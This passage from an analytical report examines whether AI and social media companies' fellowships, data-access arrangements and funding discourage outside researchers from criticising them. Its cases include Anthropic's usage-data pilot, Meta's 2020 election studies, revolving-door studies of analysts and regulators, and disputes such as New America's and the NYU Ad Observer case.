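None of the ten criticises a company's conduct or argues for a policy that Anthropic opposes. However, Anthropic picked nine of them to advertise the programme, and a company would not choose attacks on its managers for that purpose. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* provides a wider sample, though it doesn't mark which work is by fellows and which is by employees. It lists about 45 research posts from April 2025 to July 2026, and none of their one-line summaries criticises how a company has acted. The closest is a study that found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities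 in the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

I doubt that the fellows' lack of visible criticism of Anthropic's conduct is much evidence of fear. Anthropic recruits them to run technical experiments, and a paper on its lobbying would fall outside that work. It is still unclear whether the fellowship also discourages them from writing such criticism in their own time.

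Employees have been blunter, at least after leaving. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned in alarm at what he had seen in three years as a researcher at Anthropic. About 100 million people saw his posts. Coxon joined before the fellowship existed, and he would have seen far more of the company's conduct than a fellow does in four months with public models.

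### How hope of a job could cause restraint

Over 35% of fellows from past groups later joined Anthropic to work full time on AI safety. In an earlier notice, the company said that over 40% had received a full-time offer. The figures can both be right, because some people turn offers down and the two figures cover different groups. Anthropic tells applicants that it doesn't guarantee a job, but a one-in-three chance is very good for an employer that so many people want to join.

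The company has also become more open about recruiting. In 2024 it looked for people who were excited about doing safety research full time, including after the fellowship. By 2026 its description of a good candidate included someone who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". That isn't a strict requirement, but it probably deters some policy critics from applying, such as people who think Anthropic should stop building more powerful models.

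Fellows could have a financial reason to hold back criticism. Suppose a fellow has a 40% chance of a job offer from the company. The job would pay $150,000 a year more than her next best option, and she would expect to stay for three years, so it is worth an extra $450,000 to her. She is considering writing an article about the company's lobbying, which she guesses would cut her chance of an offer to 30%. The article would then cost her $45,000 on average. She might write it anyway, but most people would at least hesitate.

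Her guess may be quite wrong, since Anthropic's managers might admire the article or never read it. But she can't see what they say about candidates, so she has to rely on what she expects, and the same calculation applies even if the company has never held an article against anyone.

When the criticism is of a model, fellows probably have an incentive not to soften it. A fellow who finds a new way to make Claude misbehave has shown the skill her mentor is looking for. Softening the result would make her paper less impressive and a job offer less likely.

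### What happens to officials and analysts

Nobody seems to have studied AI fellows in this way, but economists have studied other people who judged firms and later went to work for them. Credit analysts, who grade companies on how likely they are to repay their debts, often make this move. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia compared such analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts gave their future employers inflated ratings. They did not do this for the other companies they rated, so general optimism is unlikely to explain the result.

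*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found similar behavior among patent examiners, who granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them but didn't. This second case is closer to that of most fellows, who hope for an offer but don't end up at the company.

A study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, suggests the opposite. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues examined 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later left for firms that defend companies against the commission had generally pursued their cases more aggressively than colleagues who stayed, probably because a tough case shows off a lawyer's ability. Parts of the sample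 did show signs of leniency. In a related finding, Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) reported that more accurate analysts at the rating agency Moody's were more likely to get jobs at investment banks.

These findings fit together if what matters is whether the future employer benefits from toughness. A law firm wants to hire a lawyer who knows how to win, and her wins against other firms' clients don't hurt it. A harsh credit rating hurts the company being rated, so an analyst who might want to work there has a reason to be lenient. By this reasoning, a fellow testing models is like the SEC lawyer, because Anthropic can use both her skill and her findings. A fellow considering an article on Anthropic's lobbying is more like the credit analyst, because her criticism could hurt a company she might want to join.

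The comparison is limited because analysts have to issue ratings, and researchers can tell when a rating is too favorable. Fellows have no duty to judge their sponsor, so researchers have nothing to measure if a fellow holds back. I suspect the fellowships do reduce criticism of the companies' conduct, but only slightly in total, since few of these engineers would have written much of it.

The same worry can arise with senior people who were never fellows. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, advised the university's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on AI and helped it get access to several companies' models, including Claude. Less than three weeks after Harvard announced that he was stepping down as adviser, he joined the trust that oversees Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its board, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks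 After Stepping Down* (2026). Nothing in that report suggests that he favoured Anthropic as an adviser, and the trust is supposed to restrain the company. But a university choosing between AI suppliers would probably want to know if its adviser was discussing a position with one of them.

Joe Carlsmith was unusually open about a similar move, from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, to Anthropic. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets out his views on safety-minded people working at AI companies. In it, he says that he speaks only for himself and that he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. Most people would show such a post to a new employer out of courtesy, but doing so let Anthropic see a public discussion of itself before the public did, at a time when Carlsmith had good reason to avoid a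 quarrel.

### Fellowships for professors and lawyers

The early fellowships probably removed few independent critics, because most of the recruits were engineers and scientists new to the field. In autumn 2026, Anthropic advertised two programmes aimed at people with more to say about the company.

The Anthropic Residency is for professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers. Placements last from six weeks to six months. Anthropic will pay residents at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year to work on problems that its researchers have outlined. It aims for every resident to be able to continue in AI research full time, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

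The second, Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, is for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. It pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months and gives fellows the access that the earlier fellows lacked, including to internal tools for evaluating models. Fellows assess how well Claude reasons about hard questions in their field and help improve its reasoning. Applicants must already use Claude in their daily work.

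This could produce excellent model criticism. A law professor who spends four months building difficult cases will learn a lot about where Claude's legal reasoning fails, although her project is meant to improve Claude and the advertisement doesn't promise that she can publish what she finds. But the scholars who qualify are also those best placed to write about whether AI companies should be liable for the harm they cause, or need a licence. Their four-month absence hardly matters if they then write about these questions with a better understanding of the technology. Those who hope for another $167,000, though, have a stronger reason to be cautious than a young programmer does, because they write about the subjects on which Anthropic has most to lose.

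OpenAI's Safety Fellowship is also open to social scientists, and ethics is one of its priority areas. A fellow could in principle write about how AI companies should behave, though her mentor would be an OpenAI employee.

### The people who would not otherwise be there

The best reply to these concerns is that the fellowships create researchers. Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning, and it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and computer security. Two hundred people working for four months each amounts to nearly 70 years of full-time research. If a fellow would otherwise have written software for a bank, the fellowship hasn't removed a critic, and it has taught one more person how these models fail.

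Many fellows don't stay with the sponsor. Anthropic says it has helped "many more" of them to do safety work at other organisations, but doesn't say how many went to governments, to groups that evaluate AI models, or to rival companies. Where they went affects how freely they can criticise AI companies. A former fellow who tests Claude for a government can publish findings that Anthropic doesn't control, and would know from experience where to look. One who joins a rival company gains little independence, because she can't easily criticise her new employer either.

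Fellows who join Anthropic can still find faults in its models, and may have more influence over whether the company fixes them, but they are no longer outsiders. If 70 of 200 fellows become employees, the fellowship has produced up to 130 independent safety researchers, some of whom will want to apply again.

Programmes outside the companies offer a partial alternative, but they don't remove the hope of a company job. Larkin notes that MATS fellows have mentors from major AI companies and often take jobs at those companies. A separate MATS residency gives researchers more independence. It pays them $155,000 to $285,000 a year for up to two years to pursue their own plans, but takes at most 30 people a year.

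### The timing of OpenAI's announcement

OpenAI's fellowship began with an argument about its motives. The company announced the fellowship on social media at 12:12 p.m. on 6 April 2026, hours after The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The investigation reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and had dropped safety from the most significant activities listed in its US tax filings. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) gives this sequence and says that Farrow himself pointed out the timing and that OpenAI had not publicly responded to the investigation's specific claims.

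The order of events is weak evidence that OpenAI created the fellowship in response to the article. The company had already fixed the dates and arranged desks at Constellation, which would have been hard to do in a morning. It may well have known that the article was coming, since the journalists had asked it for interviews, and it could have timed the announcement accordingly. The timing may also have been a coincidence.

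The more important complaint is that outside fellows are a poor replacement for the teams that OpenAI closed. OpenAI had promised one of these, the superalignment team, 20% of its computing power over four years, according to The Next Web. It dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year into that period. It closed another safety team that October and a third in February 2026. The fellows who arrived in September have credits and a mentor, and will leave in February 2027. In that time they can publish a good paper about a released model, but without access to internal systems they can't examine a model before OpenAI releases it, when it would be easiest to stop.

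## Conditions on access to models and user data

Most fellows at OpenAI and Anthropic test models that any customer can use. A few other outsiders get something they couldn't buy, such as an unreleased model or records of user activity. Because only the company can provide these, the outsiders have to accept its conditions. Those conditions affect which faults they can find and whether they would notice if the company had left something out.

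### Four kinds of access

In the earlier example of a medical chatbot that misses signs of stroke more often in Swahili than in English, a researcher could use free credits to discover the fault. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits, enough for 50,000 short test conversations at two cents each. With these credits, she can see only what a paying customer could see. OpenAI's ordinary usage policies still apply, which is a problem for researchers whose work involves provoking forbidden behaviour.

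With early access, an outside tester can find a fault before the launch, when the company can still fix it. The Sora artists had this kind of access, and companies also let some government institutes and specialist evaluators test models before release. The company decides how long the test lasts, and the version it releases may differ from the one tested. If the company launches without fixing a fault the tester reported, she can criticise its conduct as well as its model, unless she has signed a confidentiality agreement that stops her.

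With deeper access, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), she can study what happens inside the chatbot as it answers. She might find that it recognises a stroke described in Swahili but fails to say so, which would need a different remedy from not recognising the stroke. Anyone can do this with a model whose developer publishes the weights, such as Google's Gemma. But neither OpenAI's safety fellows nor Anthropic's usage-data partners get this kind of access, so outsiders do most of this work on open models, even when a closed model has worse faults and more users.

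Finally, data on real use would show her how many Swahili speakers describe stroke symptoms to the chatbot, and what it tells them. Her own tests can prove that the chatbot sometimes fails, but not how many people it fails. Nicholas (2024) describes a real case in *Grounding AI Policy*. After researchers found that leading chatbots often gave false information about American elections, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about any election. This may have protected voters or made it harder for them to learn how to vote. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because they didn't know how many people asked Gemini about elections or what they asked.

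AI companies shared no data of this kind when Nicholas wrote, but Anthropic and OpenAI now share some. OpenAI gives it to economists under a non-disclosure agreement and reviews their research before publication. Anthropic limited its review to four subjects and has described its pilot in enough detail for outsiders to judge the arrangement.

Usage data can support policy criticism by showing that a harm is common enough to need a law. It is much less useful for criticizing a company's conduct, because it doesn't show what managers knew.

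### How Anthropic's pilot worked

Anthropic chose its three partners partly because they had expertise it lacked. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), it also had existing relationships with them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot. That is a sensible way to run a first attempt, but it gave researchers unknown to Anthropic little chance of a place. Anthropic has since invited other researchers to register their interest.

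The work began in February 2026 and went roughly like this:

1. Each team wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as what task the user was working on. Anthropic staff helped to phrase them.
2. Anthropic ran the questions on WildChat, the public dataset, where the team could read the conversations and check Claude's answers.
3. The team revised its questions for the last time, and Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed them.
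4. Anthropic drew a separate sample of about 250,000 conversations for each team, and Claude answered the questions.
5. Software grouped similar answers to the open-ended questions, and Claude described each group. The system dropped or merged groups with too few people or conversations.
6. Anthropic staff read every description, altered or removed some, and sent the rest to the team with the size of each group.
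7. The team had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a draft with Anthropic.

The samples left out Anthropic's business customers. The sample for METR's coding study also left out people who hadn't agreed to let Anthropic train models on their data. METR wants to know how much time coding agents save, which could be quite different for programmers who use Claude through an employer's account.

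At the sixth step, Anthropic altered or removed 1.8% of the categories it reviewed for METR, 1.9% for Stanford and 3.33% for Oxford. These categories were somewhat larger than average. Those altered or removed for Stanford accounted for 4.28% of conversations, or about 10,700 for a question that covered the whole sample. Anthropic shared most categories that described misuse, but held back those that described how people got around Claude's safeguards. It told the researchers why each time.

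Publishing a working method of getting around the safeguards would help people misuse Claude, so this seems a good reason to withhold some categories. But the low percentages, 2% or 3%, understate the loss, because the missing categories were the ones a researcher would most need to find out how well Claude's safeguards work.

The Oxford figure also leaves out one question. Anthropic removed all the answers to it because staff strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. They may well have been right, but the Oxford team could not read the conversations to check, and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had the final say on what to share.

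After reading the drafts, Anthropic asked for some corrections to how they described its tool. The people who run a tool are best placed to notice errors in how it is described. But researchers would also use a paper's description of its methods to explain why readers should doubt the data, so a right to correct that description could affect a critical passage. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the contracts explicitly let the partners publish findings that are inconvenient for Anthropic. In its summary of the contracts, Anthropic doesn't explain who would settle disagreements about accuracy or what counts as its confidential information.

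### What the partners had to take on trust

The WildChat test let the teams check whether Claude interpreted their questions correctly, though some questions that passed still gave misleading results on Claude's own traffic. METR relied on Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, so it also compared estimates of this kind with times that researchers had recorded in an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated. Anthropic released the exact results that the teams received, so anyone can repeat their calculations.

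Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm that the samples were random and complete, or that the descriptions matched the conversations. Anthropic's own staff checked an earlier version of this method and found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description. That check covered only the topics people discussed, not Claude's judgements of users' feelings or of its own behaviour. The Oxford team was studying how those two are related.

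The errors don't necessarily favour Anthropic. Anthropic instructs Claude to slightly prefer descriptions that name a harm, and Claude tends to find a problem whenever someone asks for one. Suppose Claude behaves well in 980 of 1,000 conversations. If a researcher asks what it did wrong in each and offers no way to answer "nothing", she could end up with 1,000 faults. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use multiple-choice questions, not the open-ended groups, to measure how common a harm is. This is good advice, but it means an outsider who finds an alarming group in the published data can't say how many people the problem affects.

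In one outside check, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results, and they couldn't. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to require substantially more users per group. That would protect privacy but hide rarer problems. If the minimum were 500 people, a fault that affected 300 people in the sample might never appear.

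The Imperial team tested privacy and did not check whether Anthropic had supplied the right data. Facebook's earlier work with academics shows how much such a check can matter.

### The missing half of Social Science One's data

Social Science One began in 2018 as a partnership to give academics data on the web links that Facebook users saw, clicked and shared. More than a year and a half later, Facebook still hadn't delivered the full dataset. In a statement published by the Social Science Research Council, the project's leaders complained that researchers had received only a "light" version with very little scientific value.

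The full version arrived in February 2020. In 2021 it emerged that Facebook had accidentally left out American users with no detectable political leanings, about half of its users in the country. The project's co-chair, Gary King, said dozens of papers had relied on the data, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

The error could be serious because the missing people were unlike the rest. Suppose the politically minded half of users click on ten political links a month and the other half click on two. The true average is six, but a researcher with this dataset would report ten. Some results were less affected. One team had found that the data overstated the share of clicks going to fake news by as much as four times because it included only links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, a separate problem from the missing users.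 In an addendum to their research note, the team repeated the analysis and matched Facebook's corrected figures, and their main finding held up.

There is no sign that Facebook made the mistake on purpose. According to Engadget, it came to light through a transparency report the company published in August 2021, which gave outsiders a second set of figures. Until then, the researchers' freedom to publish had not helped, because they had no way of knowing there was anything to report.

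AI researchers could get a second set of figures from users. Nicholas suggests that people could donate their chat histories, either through a company tool or through a browser extension that doesn't need the company's permission. Donors wouldn't be typical users, but if 12% of donated Claude conversations were about legal problems, compared with 3% in the figures from Anthropic's tool, the difference would still need to be explained.

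### Meta's 2020 election studies

Social Science One led to a more ambitious project on how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. Academics and Meta researchers changed what consenting users saw for three months and surveyed them about their political views. Outsiders can't run such an experiment without Meta's help, since only Meta can change the order of posts in someone's feed.

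| | Anthropic pilot | Meta election studies |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Anthropic paid to process the data | Meta paid for the studies; the academics took no money from it |
| Who chose the researchers | Anthropic | Two academics from Social Science One |
| What the researchers handled | Grouped results | Computer code and results, but no raw data on individual users |
| The company's researchers | Gave technical help | Helped design the studies and were co-authors |
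| Access for other researchers | Anyone can download the results | Researchers can apply to use anonymised data in a university archive |

The heads of Social Science One approached Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who had both held positions there. Stroud and Tucker then selected 15 more academics. Meta limited the choice to people who already had links with Social Science One, but didn't pick the team directly. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who observed the project, said one could argue that Meta had vetted the team in advance. He also said that some of its members were longtime critics of the company.

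Stroud described Meta's conditions in *Does Facebook change your politics?*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet. The studies had to comply with the company's legal obligations, protect users' privacy, be feasible and concern the 2020 election. She thought these conditions left the academics a lot of freedom. Once the studies were under way, Meta had no right to block a paper because of its findings, and the academic lead authors made the final decisions about what each paper reported.

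Wagner attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team. He also spoke to other Meta employees and outside experts. His account in Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, shows that Meta could still shape the research before it produced any findings. Some academics wanted to invent features that might reduce polarisation, but Meta allowed them to test only changes such as a feed in date order or leaving Facebook altogether.

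Another team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, since another paper in the project did. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. But former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything more. Outside researchers could therefore miss data they didn't know to ask for.

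Meta's researchers also recommended which papers to finish first. Three of the first four were experiments, which Meta's researchers told Wagner were the least likely to find large effects. This suited Meta, which got headlines suggesting that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. The academics had their own reasons to agree, because experiments were quicker to analyse and more attractive to leading journals.

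One of these experiments, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, covered 23,377 people. The researchers reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources to 36% in the treatment group, compared with 54% in the control group. After three months, this had no measurable effect on participants' political attitudes. The fourth paper was less favorable to Meta, finding that the political news conservatives and liberals saw on Facebook overlapped much less than earlier studies had found for web browsing.

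Meta's president of global affairs presented the results more broadly in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023). He wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation, but acknowledged that the questions were not fully settled. The journal *Science* objected to his interpretation. Wagner agreed with the journal and added that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker protested.

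Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think future collaborations should copy them. He wrote that the academics had "independence by permission" and, in a line quoted by the University of Wisconsin-Madison, that Meta had "set the agenda". Both judgments seem fair. Meta didn't control what the academics concluded, but it had a lot of influence over what they could try and what they knew to ask for.

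### The 63 temporary changes

A year later, a different team found a problem with one of the experiments. The experiment had compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 41% lower in the algorithmic feed, which suggested that the algorithm was protecting users from misinformation.

However, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed around the election, many of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. The original paper didn't mention them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimates from the Social Science One data that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period. The experiment may therefore have tested a version of Facebook that showed unusually little news from untrustworthy sources.

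As a rough calculation, suppose people with the date-ordered feed saw 100 untrustworthy posts and those with the ranked feed saw 59, a gap of 41%. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed would have shown about 78, a gap of 22%. But the drop began on election day, so it covered only about 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Allowing for that, the ordinary ranked feed would still have shown about 32% fewer untrustworthy posts than the date-ordered feed.

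This is only an illustration, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a surge in false stories around the election may have affected their estimate.

The original authors stood by their conclusions, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They pointed out that they had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, and agreed that readers shouldn't apply its findings to Facebook's algorithm at other times. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner said Facebook had announced changes publicly, but the researchers had not discussed them widely.

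*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls the changes "secret" and compares them to fitting filters to a factory's chimneys only while someone measures the pollution. The comparison is accurate about the effect on the results but unfair about Meta's motive. Meta had an obvious reason to act during a disputed election, and the drop in untrustworthy news lasted until March 2021, more than two months after the experiment ended. "Secret" is also too strong if Facebook had announced that it was changing the feed, though the public still doesn't know exactly when Facebook made most of the 63 changes or what each one did.

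The argument has since widened to whether Meta controlled the research. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two academics from the project, agree that companies have too much power over data. But they strongly reject the charge that the project gave Meta control over how to code the variables. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that using a platform's own categories makes academics' findings hard to replicate, and that failing to disclose this use makes proper peer review harder.

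The experiment on like-minded sources partly supports each side. The academics decided what to measure, but they used Facebook's software to classify each user as liberal or conservative. Outsiders would struggle to find out if the software often got this wrong. However, the paper describes the classifier, so the complaint about disclosure doesn't apply here.

Other researchers can use the archive to check the project's calculations, but they can't repeat the experiment on a feed without the emergency changes. In *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, Heiss and Freiling (2026) credit the academics with real safeguards, including Wagner's appointment, but still conclude that Meta's exclusive control of the data limited replication.

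### When is a collaboration performative?

Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "performative collaboration" for joint research that a company sets up mainly to serve its own practical goals, such as good publicity, rather than to produce good research. They consider Meta's election project an example. Their definition depends on motive, which is hard to observe and usually mixed. Meta could have wanted both good publicity and good research, and the academics plainly wanted to do good research.

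It is easier to check whether a collaboration could have produced a result the company would hate. The election studies do fairly well by this standard. The academics expected to find effects on people's attitudes, recruited enough people to detect small ones, and could have published them without Meta's approval. The main weakness was the design, because changing people's feeds for three months might not reveal whether Facebook polarises them over ten years.

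A later Meta project has worse conditions. Meta is working with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, to give four research teams data on teenage users. The teams may not ask for the specific content that the teenagers saw or shared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that in Meta's own research, content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, against 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside teams could study how long teenagers spend on Instagram, but they couldn't have found this difference without data on what the teenagers saw.

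Teenagers' privacy is a good reason not to hand over their posts. But Meta could give the teams the share of each teenager's feed that falls into a few broad categories, which it evidently calculated for itself. Anthropic's pilot shows that a company can share information about sensitive conversations without letting anyone read them.

The pilot's other strengths are that the partners set their own questions and outsiders can examine the same results. Under Anthropic's privacy rules, an unflattering finding also counts as a research result, not a privacy harm. The example in the rules is a large number of users wanting advice on cheating on their romantic partners, which would embarrass the users more than the company. A harder test of this rule would be a category showing that Claude gave thousands of people bad legal advice.

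Some further conditions would make access more convincing, whatever the company's motives. An outside body could choose the researchers. An auditor could look at the categories the company removed and check that samples are complete, as the Imperial team checked privacy. The company could give researchers a dated list of changes to its product during the study. Such a list would have avoided most of the argument about the 63 emergency measures.

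Access would also have to continue after an unwelcome result, or researchers who want more data will have a reason to soften their criticism. Meta's election project doesn't show whether access would have continued after such a result, because the company did not plan to repeat the project. A spokesperson told WIRED that Meta would not allow similar research in 2024, according to the campaign group Free Press. A company can stop providing access unless a law requires it, as European law now does for the largest social media platforms.

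Anthropic hopes to expand its pilot but found it slow and expensive to run, so it may be able to support only a few teams at a time. If it offers five places a year and gives them to researchers it already knows, most of its critics will still have to work from data that others requested.

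## What critics stand to lose

A researcher who depends on an AI company may not criticize it because she expects to be worse off if she does. Suppose she has usage data from the company and learns that its managers ignored a warning about their chatbot. If she publishes, she might lose access to the data or the next grant, or face a legal claim that she broke the company's terms. She doesn't know how likely any of this is. The company has never threatened her, and its staff may be sincere when they say they welcome criticism. But she can't find out without taking the risk, so she may instead finish a half-written paper on a safer subject.

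### Why this silence leaves no record

Two hypothetical companies each give data to 50 researchers. None of the researchers attacks the conduct of the company that supplies them, because they all believe it would cut them off. They are right about Company A and wrong about Company B, but both companies can truthfully say that they have never punished a critic.

The number of known penalties is also a poor guide to how well a company tolerates criticism. A company can punish only the people who criticise it despite the risk, either because they misjudged it or because they were willing to accept the penalty. A more frightening company will have fewer such critics, so a company with three known penalties may be more tolerant than one with none. A single well-publicised case can also scare people whom the company would have left alone.

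Asking researchers about self-censorship helps, but their answers are hard to trust. A researcher who dropped a topic may remember doing so for lack of time, and one who is afraid of a company may not want to say so. Asking about specific acts, such as whether a researcher ever took a company's name out of a draft, would probably work better than asking whether she feels free to speak.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that social media researchers with official access to a platform's data may hesitate to publish work based on scraping (automatically collecting public posts) because they could lose that access. This is plausible, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't measure how often it happens.

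### Who gets to ask a question

Financial analysts also depend on access to the companies they rate, and the data on them is better because some of that access is public. Most large companies hold a quarterly conference call where managers choose which analysts get to ask questions. Everyone hears the answers, but an analyst who asks about the one number missing from her own forecast learns more than her rivals do. Mike Mayo, a Wall Street analyst, told a Senate committee in 2002 that losing access to these calls could put an analyst at a disadvantage.

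*Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (Mayew, 2008) compared transcripts of American calls from 2002 to 2005 with the recommendations analysts had already made. Analysts who had made more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question. By then American regulators had barred companies from giving chosen analysts important information in private, so letting an analyst ask a question was one of the few favours managers could still grant.

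*Casting Conference Calls*, a later study, suggests that managers deliberately favoured optimistic analysts when choosing who could ask questions. Transcripts alone can't establish this, because they don't show who was waiting to speak, and optimists may have tried harder to get on the call. But companies that called disproportionately on optimists later had more bad earnings surprises and had to correct their accounts more often. The optimists' keenness to speak should not have predicted bad news, whereas managers who knew that trouble was coming probably preferred easy questions. An investor who bet against these companies and in favour of the others would have earned abnormal returns of up to 1.49% a month, or almost 18% a year. The study found similar evidence in Britain, Canada, France and Japan.

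*Playing Favorites* (2025), a working-paper version of the same research, gives the example of Sealed Air, the maker of Bubble Wrap. Eleven analysts covered the company, but on its April 2007 earnings call it took questions only from a few who had given it favourable recommendations. They joked with the chief executive, complimented the company on its quarter and asked almost no difficult questions.

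These studies show that managers give more access to people who agree with them, but not that analysts rate companies more favorably to get it. However, *It's Showtime*, a study of analysts' careers, cites one commentator's view that analysts congratulate managers on a "great quarter" to improve their access.

A manager doesn't need to threaten a pessimist to exclude her, because he can run out of time before reaching her question. An AI company could similarly pass over a critic when it chooses five research teams from 60 applicants, and outsiders would have no transcript to study.

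### When the sponsor's money goes to the critic's employer

The closest example in this report of a sponsored critic being penalised comes from New America, a think tank in Washington. By 2017 it had received more than $21 million from Google, from Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, and from his family's foundation. That June the European Union fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service. Barry Lynn, who ran New America's programme on monopolies, published a statement praising the fine. Within days the think tank's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told him his team would have to leave.

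Lynn told The New York Times that Schmidt had complained to Slaughter about the statement. Slaughter denied that Google was behind the decision and blamed Lynn's lack of openness and collegiality. But she had written in an email to Lynn that he was "imperiling the institution as a whole". Google said it respected the independence of the groups it funded.

Nobody has shown that Google asked for Lynn's removal, and it may not have needed to, because a think tank's president can work out for herself what a large donor would dislike. The New America case is therefore fairly good evidence that a sponsor's money can lead an institution to restrain staff who criticize the sponsor, even if Slaughter's complaints about Lynn were also true.

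Joan Donovan's dispute with Harvard is harder to judge. She led a research project there on online misinformation and worked on an archive of leaked Facebook documents. Harvard closed the project, and in December 2023 she released a complaint alleging that it had done so under Meta's influence. In 2021 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, had promised Harvard $500 million for a new institute to study natural and artificial intelligence.

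Harvard replied that its rules require a faculty member to lead such a project, that Donovan was not on the faculty, and that it had looked for another leader without success. The philanthropy said it had nothing to do with her departure. Donovan has not established that the gift caused the closure, and Harvard's explanation would apply to any project run by someone who wasn't a professor. Her case is better evidence of a problem with appearances than of retaliation, since other researchers could reasonably wonder whether a university with such a donor would defend them.

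Employees have more to lose than outsiders because the company pays their whole salary. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models. Google has said she offered to resign and it accepted.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in investigating a hack of Hugging Face. They published a letter responding to allegations about their firings, and OpenAI answered with a memo to staff and a public statement. *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the three warned the dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and from working with independent experts. The case is little evidence of how OpenAI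 treats its fellows or grant-holders. But if the three are right, outsiders could find it harder to get the information they need from employees, whatever their contracts allow.

### Did Facebook sue the NYU researchers?

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University studied political advertising on Facebook using Ad Observer, a browser extension they built that let volunteers send them the political ads they saw. Facebook seems to have sent a legal demand and later closed the researchers' accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Facebook sued the project, but neither Facebook's description of the events nor the timeline from the researchers' lawyers includes a lawsuit, and the lawyers would be very unlikely to omit one.

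*Facebook Should Lift Restrictions on Public-Interest Journalism and Research* (2020) includes a timeline from the Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University that represents Edelson and McCoy. On 16 October 2020, about two weeks before the presidential election, Facebook sent them a letter telling them to stop using the extension. On 3 August 2021 it shut down their accounts, hours after Edelson told the company that she and McCoy were studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol.

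Facebook set out its side in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021). It said the extension broke Facebook's rules on scraping and collected data about people who had never installed it. Facebook had warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, before they launched the extension, and in October it gave them 45 days to comply. It also offered them a different dataset on election ads, which they declined. McCoy replied that the "users" whose privacy was at stake were advertisers, who had agreed to make their ads public.

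The long series of warnings makes it less likely that Edelson's message about 6 January caused the shutdown. But the deadline had passed eight months earlier, and Facebook hasn't explained why it acted on that particular evening. Its privacy argument also has two weak points:

- The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, found that Facebook had left the extension itself working. The closures instead took away the researchers' use of Facebook's own public research tools, which had nothing to do with the alleged scraping.
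- Facebook had implied that an earlier privacy settlement with the FTC required it to act. Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Zuckerberg that this was inaccurate, as the company had by then admitted. He added that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

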